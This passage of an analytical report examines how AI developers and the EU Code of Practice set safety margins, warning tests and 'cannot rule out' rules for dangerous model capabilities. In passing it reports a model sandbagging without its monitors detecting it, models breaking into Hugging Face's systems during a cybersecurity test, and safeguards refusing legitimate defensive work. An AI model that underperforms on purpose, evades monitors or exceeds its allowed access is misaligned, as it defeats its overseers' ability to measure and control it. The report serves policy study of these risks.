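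Suppose a model would reach the threshold at 600 units of effective compute, so that the warning tests trigger at 100. A test at 99 units doesn't trigger the warning. The next test, at 396 units, triggers it while the model is still below the threshold. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue during the tests. In this example, effective compute could grow by another factor of 1.5 before the evaluators had to finish. With a fourfold buffer, the threshold would be at 400 units, and the model would have almost reached it when the second test began.

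A buffer fixed in compute, such as a factor of 1.5, gives less warning when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 in a little over two months and by a factor of six in about ten months. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold growth a year, those times would halve.

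Anthropic also decided in advance that if a model triggered a warning before the stronger safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already crossed it, Anthropic would lock access to the weights and consider deleting them. If the warning had come too early, Anthropic would design new tests and update the policy before resuming training.

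The policy also covered false clearances, in which a released model proved more capable than its tests had shown. Anthropic would then stop offering the model to new customers and check how existing customers were using it. The company expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

The policy allowed evaluators to start with a simple multiple-choice test and run a more thorough one only if the model scored well. This saves effort, but it makes the buffer depend on the multiple-choice test. A model that did worse than expected on textbook questions but was unusually good at practical work might never be given the thorough test.

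### Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, followed a similar plan. The company calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design "early warning evaluations" for these tests, and it had to be confident that a model would pass them before the model came within either interval of a critical level.

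Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. If developers increase model size and training data in the same proportion, the model would be about 2.4 times as large (the square root of six), which is consistent with this estimate.

This buffer was only as large as the interval between tests. With the warning at 100 units and the critical level at 600, a model that narrowly avoided the warning at 99 units could reach 594 by its next test, leaving almost no room to finish testing. A model could also gain from both more compute and better fine-tuning in the same three months, and a buffer large enough for one of these gains might not cover both. However, the sixfold buffer was a minimum, because evaluators who wanted to be confident that every model would trigger the warning in time would have had to make the tests easier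 to pass, and a typical model would then have triggered it earlier.

Both companies had to extrapolate beyond the strongest model tested. To design a test that triggers at a sixth of the dangerous level of compute, a developer has to know how the dangerous ability grows with compute. If the ability appears suddenly, as Barnett and Thiergart warn it might, a model with a sixth of that compute may not trigger any of the warning tests.

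### Adding an allowance for later gains

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much a model can gain after training from techniques such as better prompting, access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. Because the techniques improve different tasks, the paper converts the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark alone and 55% with a search tool. If a model without the tool needs five times the training compute to score 55%, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is five.

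Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain of more than five, and some of more than 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures come from models that are several generations old. Davidson and colleagues estimated them from published results without running new experiments, and researchers tend to publish techniques that work. A fivefold gain on one benchmark may be much smaller on another, and two techniques that each give a fivefold gain by fixing the same weakness will not give a 25-fold gain together. Still, the estimates show that users could plausibly increase a model's effective compute several times over without further large-scale training.

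If a developer already uses the best known techniques in its tests, the buffer only has to cover techniques that the evaluators failed to use or that someone discovers later. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly took this approach, because it counted a model as dangerous if known techniques could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost.

Suppose those could be worth a factor of five, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The two factors multiply, because the new technique works on a model that has already grown:

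buffer = 4 × 5 = 20

If a model would reach the threshold at 600 units, the warning test has to trigger at 30. A model just under 30 units can grow to 120 before its next test, and a fivefold gain from the new technique then makes it perform like a model with 600. With a sixfold buffer, the test would trigger at 100 units. A model just below that could grow to 400 before its next test and, with the new technique, perform like one with 2,000, more than three times the threshold.

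The 20-fold buffer does not account for miscorrelation between the cheap and the costly test. In the invented example with twelve models, miscorrelation required a guard band of 11.4 points on the costly test at 95% confidence. If each doubling of effective compute adds 6 points to the costly score, 11.4 points correspond to 1.9 doublings, or a factor of about 3.7. Including this factor would raise the buffer to about 75-fold. The developer could use a smaller buffer, since it is unlikely to need all three allowances in full at once.

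A large buffer requires a developer to adopt stronger safeguards much earlier. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, a 20-fold buffer means adopting them about 16 months before a model would reach the threshold without the new technique, and a 75-fold buffer almost two years before. During that time, the developer would treat many harmless models as dangerous. Better elicitation would allow a smaller buffer with no extra risk, because the tests would already include more of the possible gains.

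### Buffers in time and the speed of progress

A rule such as "test every three months" is easier to follow than one based on effective compute, but how much it protects depends on how fast models improve. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tracks that improvement with a "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, and most of the tasks are in software.

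METR estimated that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR later corrected the values of some recent models downward by up to 20%, which would make that doubling time slightly longer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (2026). Its figure is for a stricter version of METR's measure that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

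If d is the doubling time, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over a period t:

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.2 times |

Suppose a developer expects harm from a model that can complete 40-hour tasks, and it tests every six months. If the task length models can handle doubles every seven months, the developer can wait until a model reaches about 22 hours before strengthening its safeguards. If it doubles every four months, the developer has to act at about 14 hours, and if it doubles every 89 days, at fewer than 10. A developer that assumed seven months when the true figure was 89 days would clear a model at just under 22 hours. Six months later, its models could complete tasks of about 92 hours, more than twice the 40-hour limit.

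The trend is also uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute found that two models from 2026 exceeded the trends it had calculated from its cybersecurity tests. If a developer bases its buffer on the average trend, any model that improves faster than average can use up the buffer before the next test. The developer therefore needs a further allowance for such models, which it could estimate from how far past models have departed from the trend.

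METR's figures probably overstate how much improvement a three-month or six-month interval had to cover in the first policies. The figures compare successive models, many of which involved much more training, but the companies had a separate compute rule for added training and used the time interval mainly to cover fine-tuning and tools. Task length is also not the same as dangerous ability, since a model might get much better at long programming jobs without becoming any more useful in a biology laboratory.

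### How the numbers disappeared

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer after 13 months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the fourfold compute interval but extended the time interval from three months to six. A model needed a full assessment if it was at least fourfold ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better method.

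The company explained in the policy's changelog that testing every three months had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and had left them less time to improve their methods. Anthropic also considered the science of evaluation too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate informally how further training and research would affect a model's results.

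The 2024 policy was stricter in one respect. Anthropic had to make a convincing case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available techniques improved surprisingly fast. If Anthropic couldn't, it had to treat the model as if the model had crossed the threshold. This is why it applied stronger safeguards to a model as a precaution in May 2025. The case had to include some margin for changes in the months after testing, such as a customer fine-tuning the model or a thief modifying a stolen copy. Anthropic admitted that the effects of these changes were very difficult to estimate.

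Two updates in 2025 changed the thresholds and security rules, but the changelog lists no changes to the testing schedule. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no compute interval or numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it does not define that phrase numerically.

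Anthropic says in the new policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong overall argument that the risk is low. It also no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind, because it believes that a pause by one company could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still commits to delays in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

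Google DeepMind dropped its numbers less than nine months after publishing them. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, the company said only that it would test its most powerful models "regularly". It introduced the term "alert threshold" for a test result warning that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If faster progress made the buffer inadequate, the company could test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

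Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) followed in September and tied testing to events. The company would assess a new model's risks for its first external release, and would assess later versions if their capabilities had increased materially. For the risk that a model speeds up AI research, the company could base the alert threshold on its experience using the model in research instead of on test scores.

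Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, appeared in April and kept this approach. The company now says it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels, but not how much earlier. It also added lower levels, called tracked capability levels, at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. These give the company a reason to act sooner, but they are separate thresholds and do not measure the distance to a critical level. The version history describes only the latest changes, so it does not explain why the company removed the sixfold figure.

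| Policy | When the company tests or reports | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase or six months of improvements | Some headroom, no number |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, plus analyses of significantly more capable models | No number |
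| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning (an aim) | Sixfold in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Regularly" | Alert threshold, no number |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026 | At a model's first outside release, and after material gains | Alert threshold, no number |

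The event-based rule gives cheap tests more influence. Under the 2026 framework, Google DeepMind decides whether a new version needs a full assessment partly from its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations as a check. If fine-tuning improved a dangerous ability much more than it improved benchmark scores, and the company skipped the lighter evaluations, it could release the new version based on an old assessment.

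### Were the buffers weakened?

After the 2024 revision, critics said that Anthropic's remaining buffer was very weak and that Google DeepMind had announced a buffer without specifying the thresholds needed to apply it. The documents largely support this. Google DeepMind's first framework gave the size of the buffer in effective compute but no test scores that would trigger a warning, and the company removed the figure at the next revision. Anthropic's policy first gave a number for its buffer, then relied on informal estimates, and then on a general argument about risk.

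Anthropic's case for dropping the number is also reasonable. It explained in its original evaluation protocol why the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, but not why the interval was fourfold. Nobody had shown that a model with a sixth of the dangerous level of compute would pass the warning tests, so a company could have followed the rule exactly and still released a dangerous model. The argument for fewer but better tests also has some merit, because the Naptime project's better tools changed GPT-4 Turbo's results far more than three months of ordinary progress probably would.

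These reasons apply less well to the intervals. A developer can promise a test after every fourfold increase in compute or every six months without a mature science of evaluation, and Anthropic's 2024 policy retained such a promise while dropping the buffer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the twelve company policies published by that December had provisions on when or how often to evaluate models. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further and calls for developers to put a safety margin in writing.

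In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, policy researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave the 2026 rewrite as a whole a mixed review. They concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they pointed out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

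Publishing an alert threshold would matter most when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework allows the company to update a threshold after a model has reached it, provided the model remains far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That makes sense if the warning was a false alarm. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed something similar, but required the company to revise the policy, with its board's approval, before resuming training. If a company never publishes its threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it moved the threshold because it had learned something about the test or because it wanted to release the model.

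## OpenAI: a cheap screen, a costly follow-up and the rule for doubtful cases

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, gives each new model a set of cheap tests under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and can order costly ones if the results are worrying. It does not set its safety margin in compute or time, but when the tests have left doubt about whether a model needs stronger safeguards, it has several times applied them anyway.

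### From automated tests to a decision

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that speed up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

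Before a release, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", automated tests of a model's abilities that should roughly show whether it has crossed a capability threshold. For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that signals the model may have crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

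The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, which has three options. It can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can decide that the model has not crossed it and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and tests by outside evaluators. Management makes the final decision and can act without the group, but OpenAI's board of directors can reverse management's decisions.

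A score above an indicative threshold isn't decisive, because the group also considers how good the test was. A model with low scores, however, may be released without any costly test. False clearance is therefore the more serious error at this stage. A false alarm leads to a deep dive, which can correct it, but OpenAI has no later step that routinely corrects a false clearance, as chip design has in signoff.

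One false clearance can also affect several products. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below High, versions that it fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think their capabilities have grown significantly.

OpenAI tries to reduce false clearances through elicitation. It tests models at their most capable settings, with the best available tools, and uses a version that almost never refuses dangerous questions. It still regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use, as Barnett and Thiergart conclude about evaluations in general. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi made a similar point about the 2023 version, arguing that no testing team can draw out a model's abilities as fully as the internet will after release, so a developer should set its thresholds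 to allow for that. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, but doesn't say how many points it allows for it.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI suggests either finding a way around the behaviour or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without the company's monitors detecting it, at least in tests that pushed the model to evade them.

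### Why the same screen gets worse as models improve

OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", but the framework gives no figures for either. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of models over the capability threshold that the test flags. Precision is the share of flagged models that are over the threshold. The calculation also needs specificity, the share of models below the threshold that the test clears.

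The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's automated tests have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Before testing, the developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of having reached the threshold. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have reached it, and the tests would wrongly clear 20 of them. The tests would also clear 560 of the 800 models that had not reached it. Of the 580 cleared models, 20 would have reached the threshold, which is about 3%.

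If the models are stronger and the prior chance is 60%, the tests miss 60 of 600 dangerous models and clear 280 of 400 harmless ones. Now 60 of the 340 cleared models are dangerous, or about 18%. The general formula is:

P(reached, given cleared) = p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

Here p is the prior chance, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity.

| Prior chance of having reached the threshold | Chance if the tests clear the model | Chance if the tests flag it |
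|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 20% | 3% | 43% |
| 40% | 9% | 67% |
| 60% | 18% | 82% |

By the cost rule used earlier for guard bands, clearing a model when there is a 3% chance that the clearance is false makes sense if a false clearance is up to 28 times as bad as a false alarm. At 18%, it makes sense only if a false clearance is less than five times as bad. A developer that keeps the same test and cut-off while its models improve therefore accepts more and more risk.

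To keep the risk at 3%, the developer has to lower the cut-off. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and average 70 for models that have reached the threshold and 52 for those that haven't. A cut-off of about 57 gives the sensitivity and specificity in the example. When the prior chance rises to 60%, the cut-off has to fall to just under 45. The tests then flag 99.5% of the dangerous models, but also 77% of the harmless ones. They clear fewer than one model in ten, so they save little work.

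The problem is probably worse in practice. As models approach the threshold, more of the harmless ones are just below it, and their scores are harder to tell apart from those of models just above. Specificity would then fall even at a fixed cut-off. The prior chance is also a guess, and a developer that puts it at 20% when it should be 60% will underestimate the risk from its cleared models by a factor of about five.

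The table also bears on which models should get costly tests. When the prior chance is 60%, a deep dive on a flagged model will usually confirm what the developer already suspected. A deep dive on a cleared model could find one of the 18% that the tests missed, and it would help the developer measure the tests' sensitivity. If only flagged models get costly tests, the developer can learn how many of its alarms were false but not how many dangerous models it cleared. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests measure the right things. These would also help measure sensitivity if they included models with low scores, but the framework doesn't require that.

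A developer can raise sensitivity by using several tests and flagging a model that fails any of them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, requires more thorough testing unless a model scores below the cut-off on every benchmark. Three tests like the one in the example would together have a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 34% if their errors were independent. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model largely determine its scores on many benchmarks, so the gain in sensitivity would be smaller.

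METR also proposes that companies publish two scores for each dangerous capability. One is an early warning threshold, below which the company is confident that a model is safe. The other is the company's best estimate of how a model would score if it had just reached the dangerous level. Outsiders could then see the margin, which is the difference between the two scores. OpenAI's framework has only the indicative threshold, and it doesn't give the threshold scores or how far they are below the level at which OpenAI expects danger.

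### Acting when the tests leave doubt

Developers can also keep a margin by treating a model as having reached a threshold whenever they cannot rule that out. Under METR's template, a company that lacks reasonably strong evidence that a model is below a threshold must add the safeguards for that threshold and, if necessary, stop development and deployment until they are ready. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar rule.

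OpenAI's framework is less explicit about doubtful cases. It commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. But the advisory group's three options do not include treating a model as over the threshold while the question is undecided. In practice, OpenAI has gone further than the framework requires.

This rule applies the margin to the choice of safeguards instead of adjusting the scores. In the earlier example with twelve models, the developer could be 95% confident that a model was below the capability threshold if it scored 56 or less on the cheap test, and 95% confident that it had reached the threshold only if it scored about 98 or more. Under the rule, every model that scores between those values gets the stronger safeguards, because the developer can't be confident either way.

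If "rule out" means 95% confidence, the threshold under this rule is therefore 56, the same as with the guard band. But the developer can now release models above the threshold with extra protection instead of holding them back, and can remove the protection if a costly test later shows that a model is harmless.

How much the margin reduces expected harm depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose a model has an 18% chance of having reached the threshold, and the safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm if it had. The expected harm is then the same as from releasing an unprotected model with a 1.8% chance of having reached the threshold. If the safeguards prevented only half of the harm, the equivalent chance would be 9%.

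### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic used the rule first, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added safeguards to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tightened security around the model's weights. It had not established that the model needed these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule out the need, as it had for every earlier model. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection. Anthropic explained that evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold, and that adding the safeguards early made the release simpler. It continued testing and said it might relax the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

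OpenAI followed two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. The company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had been preparing for such a decision since at least June, when it described strengthening its safeguards as its models approached that level.

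In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026, it applied the rule to cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It again lacked definitive proof that the model was at the High level but could not rule it out.

GPT-6 Astra raised the same doubt about the Critical threshold. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few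 days of internal tests and expert assessments.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor the model whenever it was used with tools. Such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also paused some training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run. The doubt about Astra was one reason. Another was that in July, during a cybersecurity test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

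On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

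Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. This evidence is much closer to the harm in question than a benchmark score. Some extrapolation is still needed, because the definition refers to "many" systems and the examples come from one browser and one operating system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

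OpenAI's response in August was weaker than its framework seems to require for a Critical model. OpenAI had committed to halt further development of any such model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new controls. OpenAI had not added those controls to the framework, though it could argue that they were the missing Critical standard.

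### What the rule costs and what it leaves out

The main argument for the rule is speed. A company that waited for a laboratory trial would have to delay the release or go ahead without protection. With Astra, OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it had a firm answer, which turned out to be yes. The rule also gives a developer a reason to improve its costly tests, because better evidence is the only legitimate way to avoid the extra safeguards.

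However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has attached a probability to "cannot rule out". In the screening example, one developer might count a 3% chance for a cleared model as ruled out, while another might insist on 0.1%, and both would be following the rule. Zach Stein-Perlman of ailabwatch made a related criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He considered the 2025 version better than the first, but wrote that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

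Another weakness is that the rule helps only if someone has doubts. A model that scores below every indicative threshold may never reach the stage where the advisory group asks whether it can rule out danger. So although the rule protects well against error in borderline cases, it offers little protection when the screen misses a dangerous model.

Stronger safeguards do not remove all of a model's risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past separate filters and monitoring. The calculation above depends on how much harm all these layers would prevent together, and OpenAI did not give an overall figure for that.

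The rule burdens users when safeguards block legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. It warned that they might slow or stop defensive security work, and even long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits will also stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing flaws in their own systems. If attackers use AI from elsewhere, leaving those flaws unfixed is a safety risk as well as an inconvenience.

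Since OpenAI concluded that Astra really was at the Critical level, these are the drawbacks of a correct decision. When Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were released, their developers had not established that the safeguards were necessary, so users may have lost some help unnecessarily. Judging whether the rule was worthwhile would require knowing how many legitimate requests the models refused because of it and how likely each model was to have reached the threshold.

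The rule is least useful when models reach the maximum score on the cheap tests. If every new model scores 100%, the screen flags all of them and has a specificity of zero. A developer can then simply treat every model as High, but the scores no longer help it decide whether one is also Critical. OpenAI addressed this for Astra by writing a harder test and bringing in experts. The new test includes only 20 flaws for models to work on, so the score of a model that succeeds on half of them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and a later model may soon solve them all.

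There is also no level above Critical. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Once a developer's models are well past the last threshold, it can no longer use "cannot rule out" to decide how much to strengthen its safeguards.

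### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way. No new version seems to have appeared by the start of December. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet new laws, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

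OpenAI has since changed some of its practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in late September the company published guidelines for safer training and said it was working on a framework to codify them. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes how the company introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the cannot-rule-out rule does, and could cover a model whose benchmark scores are all at the maximum, but it needs a stated standard of proof just as much as that rule does.

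On 30 November OpenAI proposed a new basis for capability thresholds that all developers could share. In an essay summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company favoured perplexity, used together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln q)

Here q is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Unlike a benchmark score, perplexity doesn't reach a limit when a model answers every question correctly, and a developer can measure it throughout training with little compute. In 2023, Anthropic planned to use a similar measure to track effective compute.

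Perplexity is also less directly related to harm than a cybersecurity benchmark is, so it would probably need a wider margin. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that developers would find it hard to compare their figures. OpenAI has published its own models' progress on the measure, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from its internal code. Pachocki also said that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Training in reasoning could therefore make a model much better at finding software flaws while hardly changing its perplexity, and the model would wrongly pass a threshold based on perplexity alone.

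## The EU Code of Practice: a written duty to include a safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but it lists what the margin must cover and requires companies to explain it to a regulator.

### Legal status and enforcement

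The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it describes as carrying "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web page run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reproduces the part of the Code that applies to these models.

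Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which the European Commission says involves less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't follow it must show compliance in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

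Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains.

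The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

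### What the margin must cover

Measure 4.1 of the Code contains the rule on margins. It first requires signatories to define measurable "risk tiers", the Code's term for capability thresholds, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and applies these criteria with a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also act if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable.

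The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. For the sources of risk, the Code's example is a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, which is what the numerical buffers in early company policies were meant to cover. For the assessments, the examples are under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. For the safeguards, the examples are people getting around them or turning them off. A small error in estimating how well the safeguards work can matter a lot. If tests suggest that they prevent 90% of the harm but they really prevent 80%, twice as much harm gets through as the tests suggested.

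A company could express most of this margin as a number. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, sets a tier for cyberattacks at the point where a model has a 50% chance of solving challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. If the length of challenge that models can solve doubles every four months and the company assesses its models every six, allowing for growth between assessments lowers the limit to about 2.8 hours. If better tools have typically raised its older models' results by half, the limit falls to about 1.9 hours. The company would still need a separate allowance for its safeguards.

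### Under-elicitation and the record of past assessments

The Code requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. The safety margin accounts for capabilities the evaluators still miss.

A company can estimate this by retesting its older models. If a model scored 40 at release and scores 52 a year later with better prompts and tools, the original test missed 12 points of what users can now get from it. Some of those points may come from techniques that nobody knew at the time. The company should count these points only once, either as under-elicitation or as improvement after the assessment. It could retest when evaluation methods improve, which the Code gives as one example of a reason to reconsider whether a model's risks are still acceptable.

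To take account of historical accuracy, a company needs a record of what its cheap tests predicted for each model and what costly tests, incidents or experience later showed. It needs the same pairs of results to calculate a guard band. The Code requires companies to keep much of this material, though it doesn't explicitly require them to compare predictions with later findings. They must monitor models after release and keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years. They must also forecast when they will reach the next risk tier, which they can later check against what happened.

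A short record of correct clearances is weak evidence that false clearances are rare. Suppose a company has cleared eight models, checked each with a costly test, and found no false clearances. If its true rate of false clearances were 31%, it would still get eight correct results in a row about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). It could therefore be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 31%. To bring that limit under 5%, it would need 59 correct clearances in a row.

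The Code refers to "similar assessments", which could include those of other companies. If three companies each had eight checked clearances with no errors, and their methods were similar enough to pool the results, the combined record would lower the limit to about 12%. A cleared model that nobody checked afterwards should not count as a success.

### What companies must report

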